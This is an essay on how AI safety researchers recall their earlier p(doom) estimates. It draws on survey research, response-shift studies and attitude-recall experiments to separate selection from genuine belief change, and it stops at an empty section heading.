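# Recalling One's Earlier AI Risk Estimates, and How Memory Distorts Them

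## The estimate then, the estimate now and the estimate remembered

Many people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, can state their current p(doom). This is the probability they give that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Few of them wrote down their estimate when they joined the field, so anyone who wants to know it must ask them to remember. Psychologists have found that people remember their past opinions poorly and usually recall them as closer to their present opinions than they were. A survey of remembered estimates may therefore give a wrong picture of how the field came to hold its views.

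### What p(doom) figures look like now

The term has no fixed meaning. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. There is also no scientific method for arriving at the number. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the chance at 10% to 20% and says that people who offer such estimates are reporting a "gut feeling". Other well-known people's views cover nearly the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

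Expert panels answer more exact questions and give lower figures. The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others who answer forecasting questions every month. In May and June 2026 its organizers asked how likely it is that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Neither number is strictly a p(doom), because the question counts catastrophes far short of extinction and excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die.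 Since the median differs fivefold between the two scenarios, an expert who remembers saying "10%" but not the question or the assumption behind it remembers very little of the estimate.

Papers published in 2026 still use the median and mean from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In that survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares chatbots' estimates with these human answers and reports that the middle 90% of the human answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the survey used four wordings of the question, three of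 which had a median of 5% and one a median of 10%.

A number like this is a poor guide to how much a person worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI. The answers suggested that existential threat was not their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put 5% on extinction and still name something else as their biggest worry.

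### Why the starting figure matters

People who work on existential risk from AI give higher estimates. Small polls of them have tended to return medians between 10% and 30%, though the polls differed in their wording and in how they found respondents. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, but its exact size is unreliable because only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship program.

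Such a gap could arise through selection, in which beliefs differ because of who enters and who stays in a group, without anyone changing their mind. People who already think the danger is great may be the ones who join, and people who think it small may leave sooner, since a low estimate is a reason not to spend a career on the problem. The gap could also arise through within-person change, a change in one person's belief between two dates. In that case, people join with ordinary estimates and raise them afterwards because of what they read, what they see AI systems do, or what their colleagues think.

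A single survey cannot show whether people in a field have changed their estimates or whether people with different estimates have left. If everyone now in the field says 30%, they may all have joined with that estimate, they may all have joined at 10% and risen, or half of the recruits may have joined at 10% and since left. Field's data have a similar ambiguity. The experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the field's basic concepts, and Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That would help if learning the concepts makes people more concerned, but much less if people learn them because they are already concerned.

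How an outsider should interpret the field's high estimates depends partly on whether people held them before they joined. If people came in at 10%, studied the arguments for some years and ended at 30%, then at least those who look closely at the arguments find them persuasive. But if they already said 30% and looked for work to match, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what each of them already believed. Both inferences are uncertain, because newcomers may raise their estimates to meet their colleagues' expectations, and people who came in worried may simply have seen the danger early. An outsider who knows only the current estimates can't begin to work out which happened.

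Two mathematicians came to AI safety by different routes. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman left because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Tsimerman's worry therefore came before the job, whatever estimate he gives next year. Gowers agreed to sit on the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute while less worried than Tsimerman and unsure how worried to be. If Gowers gives a high estimate in 2030, a good part of it will probably be within-person change. Researchers will be able to compare what Gowers remembers then with a blog post from October 2026, a kind of record that hardly anyone else in the field left when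 entering it.

Selection and within-person change can also affect the same group of people, as they did at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and then discussed it with Greg Kestin of the Harvard physics department, who raised counterarguments. The audience answered an anonymous poll before and after, with a question adapted from one AI Impacts used in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 89 people who answered both times gave an average estimate of 50.5% before and 56.9% after.

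So most of the gap between this audience and the AI researchers of 2023, whose mean estimate was 16.2%, existed before Soares spoke. Some of it came from the question, which told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and some perhaps from more than two years of AI progress. The audience was also not a random sample of the public, since they had chosen to attend a talk about why everyone will die. The same 89 people answered both polls, so the six-point rise after the talk can't be due to people arriving or leaving, although Kestin and Soares grant that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. If the organizers had run only the second poll, they would have recorded 57% and could not have told how much of that the talk had produced without asking people what they had thought an hour earlier.

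Ideally, we would have two dated answers from each person in the field. The expert panel now has them for a related question, how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) made in the summer of 2025 with those the same people made about nine months later, so the comparison doesn't rely on memory. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Some individual forecasts moved much further, with 15% of participants going up by more than a full level and 11% going down by more than one.

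Almost no records exist of people's p(doom) at the time they joined AI safety. People entered the field over many years from mathematics, philosophy, software and elsewhere, and few were surveyed when they arrived. Researchers can't collect those estimates now, but they can add a question to the next survey asking what respondents would have said when they started. The main appeal of this approach is that it takes almost no effort.

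### Three numbers and two kinds of change

People talking about how someone's views have "moved" tend to confuse the person's original estimate, their current estimate and their memory of the original. A hypothetical researcher put the risk at 10% when she joined the field and now puts it at 30%. Asked for her original estimate, she sincerely answers 25%.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented researcher |
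|---|---|---|
| Original estimate (P) | The probability she held, or would have given if asked, when she joined | 10% |
| Current estimate (C) | The probability she gives now | 30% |
| Recalled estimate (R) | What she now says her original estimate was | 25% |
| True change (C − P) | How far her estimate moved | 20 points |
| Recalled change (C − R) | How far it moved by her own account | 5 points |

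The words "or would have given if asked" cover the many people who join without ever having put a figure on the danger. The date of joining also needs some care, because a newcomer's estimate may change considerably between the first day and the end of the first month. At the Harvard event, 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher answer after about an hour of talk and discussion.

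The remembered estimate, R, is accurate if it matches the original estimate, P, even if P was a bad forecast. Whether 10% or 30% is the better estimate of what AI will do is a separate question.

Subtracting the true change from the recalled change leaves P − R. The current estimate cancels out, so the error in her recalled change equals the error in her memory of the earlier estimate, with the sign reversed. Here it is 10 − 25, or −15 points. She remembers her starting point as 15 points higher than it was, so she reports 15 points too little change.

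Here the recalled estimate hides a change that happened, which is one of the two mistakes it can produce. Someone who had only C and R would conclude that this researcher was already alarmed when she entered the field and has moved a little since. In fact, she added two thirds of her present estimate after she entered. If the whole field were like her, its alarm would look like the result of selection for people who were already alarmed.

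People can also make the opposite mistake and remember a change that never happened. Suppose she has said 30% from the start but now remembers first saying 10%, perhaps because she thinks of her early self as naive. Her estimate hasn't changed, but she recalls a rise of 20 points. If everyone in a field misremembered this way, the evidence would seem to have persuaded them, when they had entered the field with their current views. In milder cases, people exaggerate a real change. Someone who went from 10% to 30% may remember starting at 2%.

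### Bias, noise and dishonesty

Neither mistake involves lying. A researcher who remembers estimating 10% but says 25%, to seem to have seen the danger early, is lying about an accurate memory. The invented researcher sincerely reports what she remembers, but her memory is wrong. Doubting a recalled estimate therefore doesn't mean accusing anyone of bad faith. An anonymous survey removes much of the motive to lie, but it doesn't help when someone sincerely remembers the wrong number.

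People who have simply forgotten their earlier estimate and guess may guess too high or too low. These errors are noise. They have no common direction, so they largely cancel out over many people. If a hundred researchers all estimated 10% when they joined, and their memories are typically off by five points either way, the average of their recalled estimates will very probably fall within a point of 10%. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. If all hundred remember 25%, the average is 25%, and surveying ten thousand such people would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

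Random memory errors can still distort the results. Someone who joined at 30%, still says 30% and vaguely remembers 24% will appear to have changed their mind, so a count of people who changed their minds will be too high even where the average is right. Because probabilities can't go below zero, a researcher who joined at 10% can err downward by at most ten points but upward by as many as ninety. Random guessing can therefore raise the average remembered estimate of a group that started low. The median is less affected by this, so it is safer to use for estimates near the bottom of the scale.

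## Whether there was an earlier estimate to remember

The invented researcher had an estimate of 10% when she joined, and the only doubt was whether she remembered it. Many people who enter AI safety have no such clear estimate to remember. They may never have put a number on the danger, may have given several, or may have used the number for something other than what they now call doom. Some can't say when they joined. When asked for a past estimate, people in these positions will usually give one, but it isn't obvious what would make it right or wrong.

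### Worry without a number

Suppose a software engineer joined the field in 2021 because the arguments about AI frightened him, but nobody asked him for a probability and he never worked one out. The definition of the original estimate covers him, since it includes what he would have said if asked. But that estimate has one correct value only if his answer would have been roughly the same from one day to the next. Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because interviewers often ask voters about issues the voters have never needed a view on, and most answer anyway.

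The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, as Smith (1981) recounts in *Nonattitudes*. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they typically matched just as well. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and picked an answer almost at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. His model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who guessed anew each time, and it predicted the later correlations almost perfectly on one question about power and housing.

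Other evidence suggests that people give opinions they don't have. Smith reports that when interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one study from the 1950s, between 14% and 47% of the people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue. But Converse's critics, including Christopher Achen, thought that people had stable attitudes, which vague questions measured badly. If Achen is right about people like the engineer, a good question in 2021 would have measured his definite level of worry, whereas if Converse is right, he had no definite level to measure. Smith thought many people were somewhere between having an attitude and not having one.

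In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain how someone can care about an issue and still have no fixed answer. They start from interviews with the same Americans in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold conflicting "considerations", or reasons for taking one side or the other, and answer from whichever come to mind. The previous question can affect which considerations those are. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

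The engineer fits this account well. In 2021, his answer could have depended on what came to mind. He might have said 30% the day after reading an alarming essay and 5% after lunch with a colleague who thought the whole subject silly, and he would have meant both. His original estimate is therefore a range of answers he might have given. No single number in that range is the correct one, though 90% would be plainly false. He could truthfully reply that he had no number, but that he was worried enough to change jobs and would probably have said something between 5% and 30%.

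He may also be able to say whether he was more or less worried than he is now. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that participants misremembered their earlier ratings but could tell fairly reliably whether they had gone up or down.

AI safety researchers do think harder about AI than voters do about foreign reporters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point in a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's report on a forecasting tournament. In a survey of the public, answers had depended surprisingly heavily on whether the question asked for a probability or for odds. The employee thought this had probably affected the tournament's experts less, since most of them already had considered views. That is a good reason to trust what experienced people say about their current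 estimate, but a weaker reason to trust that they had an estimate on their first day, when many of them had not yet formed a considered view.

The Harvard event suggests that newcomers' estimates change easily. Kestin and Soares found that the estimates of people who had heard only a little about the subject rose by an average of 12 points in one evening, while eight of the ten self-described experts gave the same answer before and after. The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's, so a newcomer can leave with a much higher estimate and feel more strongly that it is their own view. There were only 15 newcomers, but the pattern is what one would expect if people new to a subject are still making up their answers.

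Even people who have an estimate in mind don't repeat it exactly. Epstein (2025) compared first and second answers from 3,427 people in three survey panels and found that second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale. Random error and the usual drift of extreme answers toward the average didn't fully explain the pattern. If the same is true of probabilities, someone who first says 2% will tend to give a higher number the next time, even if they have learned nothing new. And if a person's answers commonly vary by ten points from one week to the next, a recalled estimate that is ten points off may not be a memory error.

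### The same word for a different event

In 2018, a philosopher wrote that she estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. She now says 30%, but she counts any permanent loss of human control, at any date. Both ways of defining the risk are common.

Her 5% estimate is on record, and she can truthfully repeat it as long as she says which event it was for. But she would be wrong to subtract 5 from 30 and report that she had changed her mind by 25 points. Suppose that in 2018 she would have put 20% on a permanent loss of control. Then her estimate for that event has risen by only ten points, and the other 15 come from asking about a broader event. But nobody asked her about loss of control in 2018, so, like the engineer, she has no earlier estimate of it to remember.

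Logic doesn't help much in converting an estimate from one definition to another. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But anyone who tries to work out what the philosopher's 5% would have been under a different wording could get even the direction of the adjustment wrong.

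### Several numbers in one month

In his first month, a policy adviser gave a journalist an AI risk estimate of 5%, told his new colleagues 20%, and told a friend 40% after a bad evening. Whether one of these was his original estimate depends on why they differed. If he believed 20% and gave the journalist a lower figure to avoid sounding like a crank, 20% was his original estimate and the published figure is wrong. If he meant each figure when he gave it, he had a range that included all three. The journalist may also have asked only about the next ten years, in which case 5% and 20% can both be right. If asked now for his earlier estimate, he can answer truthfully by giving all three numbers, along with who was asking and what they asked.

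Public statements about AI risk may well have been more cautious than private ones. A commenter on the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* gives the example of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe or even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. In September of that year, the same commenter had guessed, partly from private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than 10% to a related outcome, a permanent and drastic loss of future value because technical safety problems went unsolved. This was a guess about other people, and the questions differed, so it doesn't show that anyone said one thing in public and another in private. It does mean that a dated public statement may understate what the speaker thought,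 even though it looks like the best possible evidence of an original estimate.

### No single starting date

A mathematician read an essay on AI risk in 2019, when his estimate was 5%. He joined a reading group in 2020, took a part-time contract in 2021, when his estimate was 10%, and went full-time at the end of 2022, when it was 20%. It is now 30%. There is a correct answer for each of these dates, but "when you joined" could mean any of them. He could truthfully say "10% when I was first paid for it".

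Even with the event settled, he may get its date wrong. Survey researchers call it telescoping when people remember an event as more recent than it was, and backward telescoping when they place it too far in the past. Suppose the mathematician decides that joining means his first contract, which he signed in 2021 but now dates to late 2022. He correctly remembers what he believed that winter and answers 20%. Compared with the 10% he held in 2021, this looks as if his present view had shifted his memory halfway toward 30%. If he had instead dated the contract to 2019, he would have said 5% and appeared to exaggerate how much he had changed.

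People can lose track of the period in question after only a few weeks. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, interviewed 24 cancer patients before radiotherapy and again at the end of it, typically about six weeks later. At the second interview, they helped the patients recall the first, then asked them to think aloud while judging how they had been in the week before that first interview. In 67 of the 162 answers, the patients used a different time frame from the one they had used originally. A man of 78, asked whether illness had interfered with his social life that week, described the time before his diagnosis, when he "wasn't sick". It must be harder still for people to place the start of their interest in AI risk after six years.

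### The case for the later figure

George Howard and his colleagues argued from 1979 onward that when a recalled answer differs from the original, the original may be the faulty one. This report has so far treated such differences as errors in the recalled estimate. Howard and his colleagues attributed them to response shift, a change in what a question or scale means to the person answering, so that the two answers are not in the same units. In their proposed remedy, now known as the then-test, people who have finished a course or treatment rate themselves both as they are now and as they were at the start, so that both ratings use their current understanding of the scale.

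*A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) summarizes the five studies behind this argument. In the first, participants in an Air Force workshop meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they said the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. If someone rates himself 3 out of 10 for dogmatism before the workshop, then realizes afterward that he was a 7 and is now a 5, he has become less dogmatic even though his rating rose from 3 to 5.

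Howard's team ran the workshop again with two groups. The group that rated itself before and after reported no change. In the group that gave both ratings afterwards, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, pointed out that this problem can spoil even a properly controlled experiment, because only the people who receive the training change how they use the scale.

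Those results show only that the two methods disagree. To find out which was right, Howard's team compared both with measures of change that didn't depend on self-ratings. In a program to encourage skills such as assertiveness in women, they coded participants' spoken responses to eight taped situations before and after the program. The changes they observed agreed better with the then-test than with the ordinary before-and-after self-ratings. In a semester-long course on helping skills, independent judges rated students' interviews with volunteer clients. The judges' ratings and the then-test both showed improvement, but the before-and-after self-ratings did not.

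Howard's team also asked the students in that course what ratings they had originally given themselves. On average, the students remembered those ratings almost exactly, but their then-test ratings were significantly different because they no longer agreed with the originals.

A newcomer to AI safety could be in the same position. When she arrives, she puts the risk of "severe disempowerment" at 10% because the phrase makes her think of armed robots. Three years later she understands that it also covers a world in which people have permanently lost any say over an economy run by AI, an outcome she had always thought fairly likely. She now says that her view at the time, properly expressed, was 25%. Such a case is plausible, since Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. By Howard's argument, 25% is the right baseline for measuring how much she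 has changed her mind, and the recorded 10% is misleading.

However, the argument is weaker for probabilities than for skills. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that people rating their own lives have no external standard, only their own, which can change. A probability of 10%, by contrast, meant one chance in ten in 2021 and still does. But the event the newcomer has in mind can change, and perhaps so can a loose personal habit of saying "10%" for anything small but alarming. Howard's students were also reassessing behavior that judges had observed, whereas nobody observed the newcomer's belief, so no one can check whether she judges it more accurately now than she did then.

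### New understanding or a theory of progress

The main reply to Howard is that people may be inferring their past from an implicit theory of change instead of reassessing it. A student who has just finished a course may reason that courses teach people things, so she must have been worse before it. The idea comes from the psychologist Michael Ross's work on how people infer what they used to think. Norman (2003), in *Hi! How are you?*, showed that the later judgment is more valid if response shift is at work, but the original is more valid if the answer comes from an implicit theory.

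In a study of patients who received new dentures, whether the treatment appeared to help depended on which ratings of their earlier quality of life were treated as valid. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* accepts the ratings patients gave later, which indicate that the dentures helped, but concedes that the treatment had no effect if the original ratings were valid. An AI safety researcher's later account of her earlier estimate may not come from memory at all. If she believes that everyone in the field gradually learns how bad things are, she may conclude that she must have started with a low estimate.

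Medical researchers still face this difficulty. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, asked knee surgery patients to recall how their knee had been before the operation. The average gaps between actual and recalled scores ranged from 3 to 18 points on 100-point scales. The paper calls these gaps recalibration, but a memory researcher would call the same subtraction, P − R, recall error. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 studies that looked for response shift with interviews and other qualitative methods. All 14 inferred that it had occurred, but ten acknowledged that something else, such as faulty recall, might explain their findings. In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, a working group of specialists warns against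 taking the results of any existing method at face value.

The most direct way to try to separate the two explanations is to ask people how they now rate their past health and what rating they gave at the time. In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, McPhail and Haines (2010) asked both questions of 101 older hospital patients, who rated their health from 0 to 100. The average rating on admission was 63.2. At discharge, the patients rated their health on admission at 45.7 on average, and they remembered having rated it at 47.5. McPhail and Haines concluded that most of the gap was faulty recall, because correcting for it brought the patients' own account of their improvement close to the difference between the ratings of current health they gave on admission and at discharge.

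That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrected figure equals the dated change plus the difference between the two answers about the past. The corrected figure will therefore match the dated change whenever patients answer both of those questions alike. The patients had also just filled in the same questionnaire twice, and some may have repeated their answers. The study does show that these patients, unlike Howard's students, had largely forgotten the number they first gave. A researcher who joined AI safety six years ago is probably more like the patients.

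Asking both questions would still be useful for AI risk estimates if there is a dated record. If the newcomer who said 10% now believes she said 25%, her memory is wrong, even if other factors are also involved. If she remembers saying 10% but says it misstated her view, response shift is a possible explanation, although an implicit theory could also lead her to disown an estimate she remembers accurately.

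A more detailed record from the time of entry would help decide between them. Suppose the newcomer had given 10% for extinction and 25% for any permanent loss of control. Her later figure of 25% would then fairly reflect what she had believed. If she had given 10% for both, the extra 15 points would have come from something other than her old belief.

Researchers could also explain the concepts fully to some newcomers, and define the event exactly, before asking for a first estimate. Response shift should then largely disappear in that group, because the newcomers would have much less to misunderstand. An implicit theory would still affect their recall, because they would still expect years in the field to have changed them. In program evaluation, *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that explicitly worded scales reduced the shift, which suggests that part of it came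 from misunderstanding. But *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* (2005) found larger discrepancies on questions where parents could claim socially desirable behavior, which misunderstanding alone doesn't explain as well. Some answers are socially desirable in AI safety too, though people may disagree about whether it is better to have seen the danger early or to have been persuaded by evidence.

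Any such study would affect its participants. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) describes an experiment on communication training in which filling in a questionnaire at the start clearly affected how hospital employees later rated both their current and their earlier selves. Newcomers who give researchers a probability on their first day will have a number to remember, which the engineer who joined in 2021 never had.

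## How a past belief is reconstructed and pulled toward the present one

A newcomer who gives a probability on her first day may be unable to remember it six years later. People can often remember events such as an argument or a bad job interview, but they seem much less able to remember what they used to believe. They instead work out what they probably thought, relying heavily on what they think now.

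### What people remember and what they work out

Much of a person's memory consists of episodes, which people remember from their own point of view at the time. *The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980) reviewed research on how people revise their own histories. In one example, a psychologist couldn't recall the way to a department in Toronto without going back over the last visit there, including the snow, heavy traffic and restaurants.

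A belief isn't tied to a particular place or date the way an event is. A researcher can think for eighteen months that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and on most of those days nothing happens that involves the belief. She can remember only the occasions when she acted on it, such as warning her brother or turning down a job.

In the experiments that Greenwald reviewed, people remembered information better when they had helped produce it than when they had only received it. They also remembered it better if they had considered at the time how it related to themselves. In groups, they concentrated on their own performance and lost track of what others did just before or after it. These experiments weren't about probabilities, but they suggest that the researcher will remember what she said in an argument about AI better than what her friend replied, and better than a belief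 she never put into words. If she wrote the belief down, she can reread it instead of relying on memory.

Even an accurate memory of an episode seldom includes a number. Suppose someone remembers telling her brother in 2020 that AI worried her more than climate change did. She could have said that whether her estimate of the risk was 3% or 40%. To infer her estimate from the conversation, she has to judge how worried a person who talks like that must be, and she bases that judgment on her present sense of the danger. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described something similar in 1932, after experiments in which people repeatedly reproduced the same stories and drawings. As Greenwald recounts, Bartlett thought that an attitude often comes to mind first, and that people then construct a recollection that justifies it.

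The engineer who joined in 2021 and never gave a number may have nothing definite to recall. Even people who did give one have no particular text or lesson to think back to when they try to recall the belief behind it, as Wolfe and Williams point out in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018).

### Ross's two steps

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross, whose ideas underlie the main reply to Howard, described how people fill this gap. In his account, as summarized in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001), people who try to recall an old political position start from their current one, then adjust it for how much they think they have probably changed.

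The invented researcher, who joined at 10% and now says 30%, would reconstruct her earlier estimate from her current one, without using the original 10%. She starts at 30% and applies an implicit theory, an assumption she has probably never stated, about whether a belief like this one would have stayed the same or shifted. If she holds a theory of stability, she adjusts little or not at all and answers something near 30%. If she holds a theory of change, she moves away from 30% in the direction and by the amount she thinks normal for people in her position. For example, she would arrive at 25% if she assumed that she had become slightly more worried over the years.

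Reconstructing a past estimate from the present one can still give the right answer. Someone whose estimate was 30% and is still 30%, and who assumes that such beliefs don't change, will "recall" 30% without remembering the earlier estimate. Accurate recall by people whose views have stayed the same is therefore poor evidence that they have good memories.

Ross thought that people assume their attitudes are stable, at least over short periods, unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. When their attitudes have changed, this assumption produces consistency bias, in which they remember a past belief as closer to the present one than it was. A different assumption can lead people, through the same process, to exaggerate change instead. Lowenthal and Loewenstein mention the common and apparently mistaken idea that people grow more conservative with age, which leads older people to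 remember a more progressive youth than they had.

A simple fraction measures how strongly the present pulls on a recalled estimate. It divides the distance from the original estimate (P) to the recalled one (R) by the distance from the original to the current one (C):

w = (R − P) / (C − P)

For the invented researcher, this weight of the present is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75. The weight is 0 if she recalls her earlier estimate perfectly and 1 if she repeats her current one. It is negative if she remembers starting lower than she did. It is undefined if her estimate hasn't changed, and if her estimate has changed by only a point or two, a small memory error can make the weight very large.

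A large weight wouldn't prove that Ross's explanation is right. Wolfe and Williams discuss a simpler possibility, that a person's newest reasons come to mind most easily and so dominate any attempt to say what she used to think. Lowenthal and Loewenstein add another, that people who are worked up about an issue have trouble imagining themselves calm, which implies that they will remember having been more agitated than they were. All three mechanisms could affect someone who tries to recall her old p(doom) in the week of an alarming model release, but what might help her depends on the mechanism. If she wrongly assumes that her views are stable, someone could tell her that such views often change. If recent reasons crowd out old ones, she would do better to go back to what she was reading when she joined.

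### Students whose opinions experimenters changed

In everyday life it is hard to know whether or when someone's opinion changed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording a person's opinion, changing it, and then asking the person what it used to be.

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to integrate schools racially. *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a blog post about the experiment, explains that the students returned a couple of weeks later to discuss bussing. Each student joined a small group of people who shared their view, along with a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters, who argued strongly against that view. Students tended to move toward the confederate's position. Wolfe and Williams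 report that when the students then recalled their first opinions, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had originally said. Ross interpreted this to mean that the students assumed their opinions on bussing were stable and so mistook the new opinion for the old one.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had already obtained a similar result without an outside persuader. They recorded that their students favored student control over the university curriculum, and a week later induced them to choose to write an essay against it. According to Greenwald, writing the essay moved the students' opinions by an average of about 10 points on a 60-point scale, and their recall of the original opinion was also off by about 10 points. The weight of the present was therefore close to 1 after only a week. Most of the students did not realize that their opinions had changed. Wixon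 and Laird later confirmed the findings.

Some jobs in AI safety involve a similar exercise. A new employee who privately puts the risk at 10% may spend her first month drafting a briefing that treats it as much higher. If the drafting raises her own estimate, she may not notice, and she may later say she took the job because she already held the higher one. Unlike the students, she may also have learned something true while writing, but that alone doesn't tell her what she thought before. Greenwald thinks this kind of forgetting can be useful because it lets people take in new information while still feeling that they were right all along.

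### Voters who forgot changing party

Experiments show that people can misremember their earlier opinions after someone deliberately changes their minds. Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly over years to see how well they remember opinions that changed on their own.

*Reconstructing Past Partisanship* (Niemi, Katz and Newman, 1979) used a national survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Interviewers asked people which party they identified with, whether they had ever identified differently and, if so, when they had changed. The researchers used each person's 1976 answers to work out how that person remembered identifying in 1972, then compared this with what the person had said in 1972. They counted anyone who recalled changing during 1972 as correct, since the change could have come before or after that year's interview.

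The clearest comparison leaves out independents who leaned toward a party, because the questions were ambiguous for them. Among the rest, 22.4% had moved between Democrat, independent and Republican over the four years, but only 3.6% recalled moving. Even among the 36 people who switched from one major party to the other, 89% said they hadn't changed at all.

For the whole sample, 96.1% of the people who had kept the same identification reported no change, and so did 91.1% of those who had changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein report almost the same figures from the version of the study published in 1980. The answers were therefore very little help in identifying who had changed. About 25% of these respondents had changed, and so had about 24% of those who denied changing. The ambiguous questions make recall look somewhat worse than it was, because they gave some of the leaners no way to report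 a change.

Over half of the sample gave inconsistent accounts of their political histories across the three interviews. Some were inconsistent only about the year they changed, but a quarter of the sample were inconsistent about whether they had ever changed. Among those who said in 1972 that they had changed at some point in their lives, 91% contradicted some part of this two or four years later. These contradictions are much easier to explain if people worked out their past again whenever someone asked than if they consulted a fixed record.

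Niemi and colleagues found the same general pattern in three other groups.

| Group | Changed identification | Reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| National sample, 1972–1976 | 25.8% | 5.1% |
| National sample, 1956–1960 | 22.9% | 3.1% |
| Parents of high school seniors, 1965–1973 | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| High school seniors, 1965–1973 | 42.2% | 25.2% |

The former seniors reported far more change than anyone else, but their memories weren't better. About 16% of the former seniors who hadn't changed said that they had, compared with fewer than 5% of the parents who hadn't changed. One explanation is that people expect their politics to develop between the ages of 18 and 26 and so assume that they did. Someone who joined AI safety as an undergraduate may likewise be more likely to remember a change, whether or not it happened, than someone who joined at 45.

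Political scientists had been using such recollections to estimate Americans' party identification in the years before anyone surveyed it properly. One reconstruction showed independents rising from 9% of the electorate in 1920 to 16% in 1948, but most Gallup polls from 1939 to 1948 had found between 19% and 29%. Much of the shortfall arose because interviewers before 1972 never asked party supporters whether they had once been independents. Niemi and colleagues also argued that if people overstate how stable their identification has been, a party that has grown will look larger in the past than it was. If p(doom) estimates in AI safety have risen, the same bias would make high estimates look more common in the past than they were.

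The result is milder for political attitudes. Gregory Markus studied parents and their children who stated their positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also recalled their earlier answers. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein, these positions were fairly stable over the nine years, but people remembered them as even more stable. Parents thought they had changed more than their children did, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed. Ross's account predicts this if older people assume that age has made them more conservative.

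### Changes that may not have happened

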